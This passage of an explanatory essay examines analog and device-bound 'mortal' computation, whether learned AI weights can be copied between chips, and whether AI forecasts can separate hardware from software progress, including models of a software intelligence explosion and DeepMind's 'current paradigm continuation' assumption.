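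In reservoir computing, researchers feed inputs to a complicated physical system, which can even be a bucket of water, and train only a simple program that interprets the system's responses. Because the physical system itself isn't trained for the task, it may have to be much larger than a trained system to reach the same accuracy.

Physics-aware training, which Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the real device with an imperfect digital model. Suppose a device should multiply its input by a weight but gives only 80 per cent of the right answer. The input is 2 and the desired output is 4. Training on the digital model alone would stop at a weight of 2, where the real device gives 3.2. In physics-aware training, the computer measures the 3.2, finds that it is 0.8 too low, and uses the model only to work out how the weight should change. The model overestimates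 the effect of the weight, so each correction is the wrong size but in the right direction. Training continues until the weight is 2.5 and the device gives 4.

Other methods need no digital model. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, works for systems that settle into a state of low energy. The system settles once with only the input applied. A small push then moves the output towards the desired answer, and the system settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference the push made at that weight's location. If the push is small enough, these changes match the direction backpropagation would calculate.

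A closely related method from 2021, coupled learning, holds the output at a slightly better value instead of pushing it. Suppose two adjustable resistors connect a 4-volt supply to ground, one after the other, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. Both have a conductance of 1, so the output is 2 volts. The desired output is 3 volts, so the trainer holds it at 2.1. This reduces the voltage across the upper resistor from 2 to 1.9 and raises the voltage across the lower one from 2 to 2.1. Each conductance then changes in proportion to

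(free voltage)² − (held voltage)².

This is 4 − 3.61 = 0.39 for the upper resistor and 4 − 4.41 = −0.41 for the lower one. With a learning rate of 0.2, the conductances become 1.078 and 0.918, and the output rises to 2.16 volts once the trainer stops holding it. Each change depends only on the voltage across one resistor, so the circuit doesn't need a central computer to calculate them.

Sam Dillavou and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania have built circuits that learn this way, including one made of a few dozen transistors. Because these circuits are real hardware, they partly reduce Hinton's doubts about learning on analog devices, but they are tiny compared with a language model.

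What one device has learned can sometimes be copied to another. An engineer could measure the two conductances above, set another pair of resistors to the same values, and get the same 2.16 volts.

### One set of weights for many chips

Adding random errors to the weights during training simulates what Thompson planned to do with ten real chips. A network that works despite thousands of different sets of errors will probably also work on a chip whose errors nobody has measured.

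*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this kind to two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. In simulations of noisy analog hardware, the models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals between layers. The researchers could also convert the trained models to run on low-precision digital chips, so the weights were not tied to analog hardware, let alone to one device.

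Engineers can therefore sometimes train a network once and copy its weights to many chips, even though analog devices differ. This will probably work if they train the network to tolerate errors and the chips are accurate enough.

How accurate a chip must be depends on the model and the task. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) gives simulated results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Taalas later built into its HC1 chip. The researchers trained it with 6.7 per cent noise and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. It scored 78.9 per cent without noise, 75.3 per cent with 4 per cent noise, and 67.7 per cent with 6.7 per cent noise. With noise modelled on freshly programmed phase-change memory, it scored 76.2 per cent.

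Simulated noise can be fairly realistic. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) used noise derived from measurements of hundreds of chips, and the noise closely matched other measurements that had been set aside.

Another method is a compromise between using one set of weights on every chip and training each chip separately. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep a model's original weights fixed in the analog cells and train only a low-rank adapter, the same kind of small addition that lets an HC1's owner adjust its model. In tests with simulated noise on models of up to 8 billion weights, the adapter adjusted the model both to a new task and to the hardware's errors. If a company used this method, most of the model would still come from a shared file, and only the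 adapter might have to differ between chips.

### What happened on real chips

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion weights on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips. The chips did the main multiplications in each layer and digital processors did everything else, so the test was only partly analog. The noise was equivalent to changing each weight at random by about 15 per cent.

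Llama 3's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.8 per cent on digital hardware to 51.2 per cent, while LLaDA's fell only from 70.2 to 62.8 per cent. Llama writes from left to right, so if noise makes it write "wine" instead of "water", everything that follows has to build on the mistake. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and first fills in the words it gives the highest probability, so it can leave a doubtful word until the surrounding text makes the right choice clearer.

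This robustness can require much more energy. Increasing LLaDA's steps from 64 to 512 cut its relative loss from noise from 40 per cent to 4 per cent, but each answer took nearly eight times as much energy, and saving energy was the main reason to use analog chips. The researchers provisionally estimate that keeping the loss below 2 per cent would require noise of no more than about 3 per cent for Llama and 9 per cent for LLaDA.

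Some differences between the chips had to be handled individually. The software moved weights from defective columns to spare ones and recorded their new locations in a separate map for each chip. The map contained nothing about mathematics or language, and an engineer could make a new one for another chip without retraining the model.

### Machines that compute by settling

Other analog designs do more than speed up the multiplications in an ordinary network. In June 2026, Naveen Rao's start-up, Unconventional AI, presented Un-0, an image generator based on coupled oscillators, which it ran in simulation. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) presents a similar system, also simulated, that would be easier to build.

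An oscillator goes through a repeating cycle, like the hand of a clock, and θ is its position in the cycle. In Sun and colleagues' system, oscillator i moves at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = Σ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) − bᵢ sin θᵢ.

Here K is the learned strength of the coupling between two oscillators. A positive coupling pulls them into step, and a negative one pushes them apart. The oscillators start at random positions and settle towards a state of lower energy. A small conventional network, the decoder, then turns their positions into a picture. To switch from pictures of cats to pictures of horses, the user changes only the values of b, one for each oscillator. In Un-0, the user also has to change some of the couplings, which would be slow on a physical chip.

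Researchers often rate image generators by FID, a score that compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Un-0 had a reported score of 8.86 with 4,096 oscillators. Sun and colleagues' oscillators scored 5.37, and a version with simulated magnets, or "spins", scored 6.40.

The decoder accounts for much of the system's performance. When Sun and colleagues removed the oscillators and trained the decoder to make pictures from random numbers, it scored 10.14, compared with an average of 5.41 for the full system (lower is better). Oscillators with random couplings scored 10.02, hardly better than none. Most of the oscillators' benefit therefore depends on training their couplings.

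Sun and colleagues project from circuit simulations that the spins would use about 111 nanojoules per image. That would be about 2 per cent of the total, which would be 5.9 microjoules with a decoder on an in-memory chip.

Wang (2026), in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, simulated oscillators that represent the image more directly, and estimated that a chip would use 23 microjoules per image. The system scored 27.6 on handwritten digits and 80.8 on pictures of clothing, three to four times better than earlier designs that engineers could build in analog hardware. Both kinds of image are much simpler than photographs.

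These image generators all store their learned couplings as numbers in a file, so their knowledge isn't tied to one device. A chip would load the couplings at low precision, with 5 bits each in Sun and colleagues' design and 4 in Wang's.

Thermodynamic chips make use of the thermal noise that digital circuits spend energy suppressing. In one common design, each element jumps at random between 0 and 1, and signals from its neighbours set the odds. If the signals add up to 1, for example, the chance of a 1 is

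1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73 per cent.

The start-up Normal Computing built a circuit board with eight coupled cells that used noise to draw random samples and invert small matrices. In 2025, its rival Extropic estimated that its design could match a GPU on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. The estimate came from simulation and analysis, not a finished machine.

Software for noisy chips can still be copied. Two thermodynamic chips with the same couplings will produce different samples from the same probability distribution, as would two copies of a digital program that simulates dice. What a chip has learned becomes tied to it only if training adjusts the couplings to compensate for that chip's defects.

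Living neurons are a much clearer case of learning tied to one device. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes sent the cells signals indicating where the ball was and read their activity to move the paddle. The cells received unpredictable signals after a miss and regular ones after a hit, and their rallies got longer. This was a physical experiment, but the skill was very modest. Nobody can read out the strength of every synapse in such a culture and write it into another, so whatever the cells have learned is lost when they die.

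### Grading the devices

The table applies the five properties of software-hardware separation to these devices. Some of the grades are matters of judgment.

| Device | Multiple realisability | Portability | Exact copying | Readability | Separate progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog chip that loads noise-tolerant weights | Holds | Mostly holds: the new chip has to be accurate enough | Holds for the file, not for each chip's errors | Holds for the file | Mostly holds |
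| Analog chip after further training on the device | Holds | Partly holds: another chip may need retraining | Fails | Partly holds: engineers can measure the cells, but not exactly | Partly holds |
| Oscillator or thermodynamic chip with programmable couplings | Holds: a digital computer can simulate it | Mostly holds | Holds for the couplings | Holds for the couplings | Partly holds: the model has to suit the physics |
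| Thompson's circuit | Holds: other circuits can tell the tones apart | Mostly fails: it needs more evolution after a move | Fails, although the file copies perfectly | Fails: the file omits the physical details that matter | Fails |
| Living neurons | Holds: a simple program can play Pong | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only Thompson's circuit and the living neurons come close to mortal computation in Hinton's full sense. "Analog" is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can copy an AI. More useful questions are whether a complete file of the weights exists and whether those weights would work on another chip.

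A device can also move down the table while people use it. Suppose a factory loads the same weights into a million robots, and each robot then keeps learning in its own analog cells. On the first day, a replacement robot can do everything the original could. After ten years, a replacement loaded with the factory's weights can do only what the original could do when it was new, unless the owner has regularly measured and saved the original's weights.

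### What distillation can recover

Even when nobody can copy what a device has learned, another system can learn from its outputs. This is called distillation, and it works best when the teacher provides probabilities as well as answers. If the teacher rates a picture as 70 per cent likely to be a dog, 25 per cent a wolf and 5 per cent a cat, the student can learn something about how the three animals resemble each other, which it could not learn from the word "dog" alone.

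Thompson's circuit would be easy to distil. At its normal temperature, it outputs a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kilohertz. Between those frequencies, it switches rapidly back and forth. A programmer could reproduce the useful part of this behaviour in a few lines of code without knowing how the circuit works. The program would also run on any computer, at any temperature where that computer works.

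Larger systems are harder because nobody can test every input. A student will usually resemble its teacher on the kinds of input used for training, but it may behave very differently on others. It also won't acquire a skill that the training never required. In 2019, the company Hugging Face distilled the language model BERT into one that was 40 per cent smaller and kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance on a set of language tests. However, the student started with some weights copied from the teacher, which would be impossible with a mortal teacher.

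Distillation would have to be repeated for every new analog device, but a digital model would need it only once because its owner could then make as many exact copies as needed. A company with a valuable skill on a mortal device would therefore have a strong reason to keep a digital student, even if the student used more energy than the original.

According to a reply to Hinton on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, mortal computation may not be necessary, because computing in memory brings most of the benefit while the weights are still loaded from a file.

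This seems right for the chips that companies and laboratories are now building. Analog Foundation Models are designed to work this way, and chips that keep digital weights beside the analog arithmetic also avoid the problem of drift. But the reply is incomplete, because Hinton also hoped that learning would make precise manufacturing unnecessary. If cells varied by 50 per cent instead of 5, loading the same weights into every chip would probably fail, and each device would have to learn for itself.

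## Can forecasts count hardware and software as separate inputs?

Forecasters try to measure software progress in today's AI separately from hardware progress. They estimate how fast computing power is growing and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, then multiply the two growth factors to get what they call effective compute. If every device had to learn for itself, nobody could measure software progress separately.

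Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Suppose a company trained a model last year with 10²⁵ operations and can now match it with 10²⁴, so its software has become ten times more efficient. If the company uses 10²⁵ operations again, it gets a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with last year's methods.

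According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The February article's best guess for software is tenfold a year. One year's growth in effective compute is then

5 × 10 = 50.

The software figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range is 2 to 50, so the product could be anywhere from 10 to 250. Older estimates were lower. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that computing power grew four- to fivefold a year, and its *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Multiplied together, those rates give an 11- to 14-fold increase a year.

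Most of the "hardware" growth in this sum is growth in spending. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, so the computing power used in training grows about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

### Measuring software by what is left over

Nobody can observe the efficiency of algorithms directly, so analysts usually attribute to software whatever progress computing power doesn't explain. One method is to compare models of equal ability and measure how quickly the computing power used to train them fell. There are often too few models to give a reliable rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic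 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reduces this problem by averaging over many levels of ability, but its estimate is still six times Epoch AI's best estimate.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It then restricts the data to open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

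These methods count any gain that hardware and software achieve together as software progress. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, for example, does nearly nine times as many 4-bit operations per joule as 16-bit ones. Switching to 4-bit training requires both a training method that works at that precision and a chip with circuits for it. A forecast that counted the gain as both hardware and software progress would turn a ninefold improvement into an 81-fold one.

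Distillation causes a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that training the distilled version of BERT took only 3 per cent of the computing power that the original had needed. The distilled version could not have existed without the original, so counting this as a 33-fold gain in software leaves out the computing power used to train the original.

### An explosion on a fixed stock of chips

The most dramatic forecasts depend on software continuing to improve while hardware stands still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research. AI would improve the algorithms, and better algorithms would make AI more capable, or let the same chips run more copies of it. The improved AI would then find the next algorithms faster. (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*,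 distinguish this from feedback loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them.)

Progress speeds up only if the returns to research are high enough. Analysts measure these returns by how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If the returns are 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If the returns are 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If they are 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

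This forecast depends on software progress being separate from hardware progress in a strong sense. The new algorithms have to run well on chips designed for the old ones, which the hardware lottery makes less certain. Researchers have to be able to find these algorithms without more chips for experiments, and the algorithms have to deliver their gains without larger training runs. The forecast also depends on exact copying, because each improved version has to replace the old one on every chip as soon as it is ready.

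Training a new version also takes time. Forethought considers this and the limit on experiments major obstacles, but thinks there are plausible ways around both. For instance, if an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can train it in half the time.

### How much can research speed up without more chips?

Sceptics of the explosion say that AI research is experimental, and that a million brilliant researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. Economists can express this with a production function:

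Y = (0.5Kʳ + 0.5Lʳ)^(1/r).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and r measures how easily K and L can replace each other. If K and L both equal 1 today, so does Y.

If K stays at 1 and r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace has a ceiling. With r = −0.5 and 100 times as much labour, Lʳ is 0.1 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.05)⁻², or 3.3. With unlimited labour, it is 0.5⁻², or 4. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. When r is zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

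| Research labour | Pace if r = −0.5 | Pace if r = −0.2 | Pace if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 15 | 100 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | Unlimited |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Software progress would have to be five times as fast as it is today if software now improves tenfold a year, or more than ten times as fast if it now improves only threefold. A substitution parameter of −0.5 would therefore rule out the explosion in either case, while −0.2 would allow it in both, provided that ideas did not become much harder to find.

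Forethought reports that estimates of r for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had based its argument on a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to an r of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Forethought thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because the economic studies typically covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Firms also learn to use a new mix of inputs over time, and AI might do this within weeks. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

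These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a better one. Forethought bases its own range largely on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible.

The formula also assumes a weight of 0.5 on each input. This assumption gets less attention, but the ceilings depend heavily on it. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the weight on computing power should equal its share of current spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets divide in the same way, computing power has a weight of two-thirds, and the ceilings fall from 4 to 2.25 and from 32 to 7.6. If labour is scarcer than its share of spending implies, the ceilings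 rise instead.

More copies of an AI may not mean proportionally more labour. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back millions of virtual researchers.

Despite these disagreements, the two organisations reach fairly similar conclusions. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's newsletter article says computing power is likely to be a serious bottleneck, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at about 15 per cent.

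### What the companies' own figures show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace people with computing power. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond to this change by buying far more computing power per employee.

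In the first model, the companies did respond strongly. The estimated r is about 0.6, which means chips and researchers can replace each other and there is no ceiling. The second model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive. The second model implies that labour and experiments are nearly perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves almost nothing.

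The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

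Cunningham and colleagues look at the strength of the whole feedback loop without choosing a production function. They use Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and a previous finding that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They also estimate that each extra point has recently raised research productivity by about 9 per cent.

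If algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the index rises by 0.065 points. Each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, so productivity rises by 0.065 × 9, or about 0.6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, so this produces a further efficiency gain of about 0.6 per cent. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the loop can't sustain itself. It would if each point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say that the true figure has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

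The result depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a threefold gain a year. With Epoch AI's tenfold rate and everything else unchanged, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent they estimate, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

The tenfold rate of software progress fits the index poorly. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, the index should rise by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI reports a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. A threefold software gain would imply a rise of about 18 points, which is closer. This check is rough because the rates come from different periods, but it suggests that at least one of the numbers forecasters multiply is too high.

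*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates two effects of better AI: it can do more research with the same chips, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper leaves limits on computing for training and experiments to later work, so the model cannot show whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the intelligence explosion.

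### Gains that grow with scale

So far, the multiplication has assumed that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language network. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 20.5 million.

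The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most later improvements, such as new ways of encoding word order, gave a small gain that stayed about the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the size of models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it trains on accounts for another factor of 3.7. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain from algorithms may have been 20-fold, less than the improvement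 in hardware over a decade.

Measured "software progress" can continue for years without any new discovery, because a new design's advantage over an old one can grow with training compute. Suppose the advantage doubles each time compute grows tenfold. If a company keeps the design and increases its training compute fivefold a year, the advantage will grow by 62 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar rate, 63 per cent, for a series of modern transformers measured against LSTMs. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series had a constant twofold advantage and so showed no progress.

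Multiplying separate gains can also overstate the total within software. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, the gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the same improvements used together gave a factor of only 7.9.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures assume that the trend held over another five orders of magnitude. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, and the experiments did not test improvements in data. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the trends by 25 per cent either way. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the eight-month halving time, had looked for changes of this kind in published results and reported that they were negligible. That paper compared existing models, and newer models are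 usually also bigger, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate. A controlled experiment can separate them, so Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is probably better on this point, at least for small models.

This result also weakens one of Forethought's arguments. Forethought says that if large experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips and companies could run fewer experiments of that size. But if growing training runs made old discoveries look steadily better, new discoveries could have slowed without any slowdown in measured progress.

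An explosion is still possible despite scale dependence. The chips that companies already own can train very large models, so a new design that works best at that scale would deliver its whole advantage at once. Someone who had discovered the transformer in 2023 would not have had to wait for more chips to get the 352-fold gain. But we can learn little from past growth rates about how often researchers find designs like that.

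### How much computing does a discovery need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

Many of the 36 innovations took surprisingly little computing power to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip from 2022, could do them in a little over a day at 40 per cent of full speed. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these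 nine still needed a lot of hardware, because testing a method for coordinating hundreds of chips requires hundreds of chips.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. Companies also pay to test ideas that fail, and to check whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The cost of finding a useful algorithm is therefore higher than Barnett's figures, perhaps much higher.

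Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit appeared only after companies used millions of times more compute for training. A fixed stock of chips may therefore limit the search for ideas less than it limits testing and using them.

### When economists say "software"

The economists Jakub Growiec, Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka divide all production into hardware and software in *Hardware and Software*, a 2024 working paper that has nothing to do with the encyclopedia article of the same name. Their hardware is anything that performs physical action, including muscles, lorries and computers. Their software is anything that provides instructions, including human thought as well as computer programs:

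Output = F(muscles + machines, human thought + digital software).

In a warehouse, a porter and a forklift are both hardware, and either can move a crate. A manager and a program that can each decide where the crate should go are both software. Members of the same group can replace each other, but hardware can't replace software, because extra forklifts are useless without a person or program to direct them.

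The model uses "software" more broadly than an engineer would. It counts a manager's judgment as software even though nobody can copy it, and a better-organised production line as a software improvement even if the line contains no computers. It groups human thought with computer programs because of multiple realisability, meaning that different things can do the same job. This does not imply that the two share the other four properties of software-hardware separation.

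Copying enters the model elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues calculate the supply of digital software as

knowledge × quality of the algorithms × number of computers.

In this model, the supply of digital software depends on the number of computers, because a copy costs almost nothing and a good program can run on every machine at once. Human thought depends instead on knowledge, the average person's skill and the number of people, and each person has to acquire the skill separately. Digital software is therefore not independent of hardware, since doubling the number of computers doubles the supply of software even if no one writes new code.

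Growiec and colleagues find that software, in their sense, grew faster than hardware in the United States between 1968 and 2019. Human skills contributed most to economic growth, followed by digital software. They expect AI eventually to automate all production and make growth about ten times faster. But as in the argument over research, unlimited software with fixed hardware could raise output only to a ceiling. Long-run growth in their model comes from building more machines.

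A mortal computer would count as a machine in this model, but it would have to learn its skills individually, as a person does. Buying a thousand more would not provide a thousand more skilled workers until each had learned the job. The paper doesn't rule this out, since it allows for computers that aren't made of silicon, but its prediction that software will expand to fill all available computers depends on software being easy to copy.

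### When the multiplication fails

Counting hardware and software separately works reasonably well while both keep growing as they have in the past. Suppose that computing power grows fivefold a year and measured software efficiency tenfold, but that a factor of five in the software figure would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Multiplying the two rates gives a forecast of fiftyfold growth a year, which is right as long as computing power keeps growing, because the total doesn't depend on how much of it is attributed to each input. If the number of chips is fixed, however, software improves only twofold a year instead of the forecast tenfold. Separate counting is therefore least reliable for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, which is where it is most needed. The same error would affect forecasts of what happens if a shortage of power or money stops training runs from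 growing.

The forecast can also go wrong if the kind of hardware changes. Even for digital chips, operations per second is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The figure for agents also reflects memory and the links between chips. It seems more relevant if AI agents do the research, but the growth rates for training are based on operations.

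Some analog machines have no obvious operations to count. A chip of coupled oscillators, for example, produces an image without going through a list of operations. A forecaster could count the digital operations needed to simulate the chip, but simulating a bucket of water also takes a huge number of operations, and the bucket is not a powerful computer. For the brain, counting either one operation or a thousand per signal is defensible, and the choice changes the total a thousandfold.

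Adding up operations across machines can also be misleading. When a company trains a model on 100,000 digital chips, the total is meaningful because the chips share their weights and produce one model. If 100,000 mortal machines each learned separately, the total would be just as large, but no machine would have learned more than its own share. Forecasters could still measure what such machines achieve per dollar and extrapolate the trend, but they would have only one growth rate for the whole machine and couldn't tell how much of that growth would continue if the hardware stopped improving.

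## Will computing change before superintelligence arrives?

The first superintelligence will have to run on hardware that factories can already make in large numbers, but the machines it builds later could work quite differently. So even if the first superintelligence is copyable software, its successors may not be.

If the first superintelligence arrives by the early 2030s, it will very probably run on digital chips, because no other kind is close to mass production on the necessary scale. If it takes decades, this is much less certain.

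### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on an assumption called "current paradigm continuation". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines this to mean that today's approach to building leading AI systems will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. In this approach, developers keep adding computing power and data, use learning and search to turn them into abilities, and look for algorithms that do this more efficiently.

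The assumption would be false if progress slowed to a crawl before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new approach replaced the present one. Shah and colleagues make six claims to argue that neither is likely:

1. Growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven AI's long-run progress.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years.
3. This growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable.
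4. The present approach has a large head start in expertise and investment.
5. While it keeps working, companies have less reason to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise.

The second claim relies on a 2024 study of four constraints that could stop training runs from growing: shortages of power, chips or data, and the minimum time a calculation takes to pass through a deep network. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible in 2030. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as were used to train GPT-4, an increase that would take 6.6 years at fourfold growth a year.

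Shah and colleagues discuss GPUs and similar chips when they defend these claims, but their definition does not require digital hardware. It mentions hardware only as something that allows more computing as it improves. The assumption could therefore still hold if new hardware made exact copying impossible, or fail while copying remained easy.

| Possible future | DeepMind's assumption | Exact copying |
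|---|---|---|
| Larger neural networks on digital chips | Holds | Holds |
| Larger neural networks on analog devices that each learn for themselves | Could hold | Fails |
| A new learning algorithm that needs little computing power | Probably fails | Holds on digital chips |
| Emulated human brains on digital computers | Fails | Holds |

Shah and colleagues give two examples of rival approaches: brain emulation, and AI that makes little use of learning, such as a program that follows rules written by experts.

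The assumption is also mainly about the period before superintelligence. The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to have replaced human ones by the time superintelligence arrives, so even they do not assume that people will choose its hardware.

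### How the claims have held up

Most of the claims looked sound in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the fourfold rate that Shah and colleagues used. But the target for 2030 looks harder to reach. If a leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations to train today, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 6.7-fold a year. AI has kept getting more capable, and the forecasts below rest on evidence that its progress has sped up.

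The evidence on the fifth claim is more mixed. AMD's purchase of Taalas shows that large companies will pay for unusual hardware even while the present approach is working. One reason, which Shah and colleagues anticipated, is that the rising cost of leading models makes cheaper alternatives more attractive. But most of these alternatives are new ways to run the same neural networks, so they compete with NVIDIA's chips, not with the paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it.

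If AI progress slowed sharply, rival hardware would have more time to mature and companies would have more reason to try it. Computing is therefore most likely to change before superintelligence if superintelligence arrives late.

### Rivals that lost

Several groups have tried to build special computers for AI. Lisp was the main programming language of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, but ordinary computers ran it slowly. One reason was that a value's type, such as whole number, fraction or list, is often known only when a Lisp program runs, so the computer has to check the type before it can add. Engineers at MIT designed a machine that stored a type label with every value and checked the labels while doing the addition. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines in the 1980s, but the market collapsed in about 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations with good Lisp compilers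 could do much the same work.

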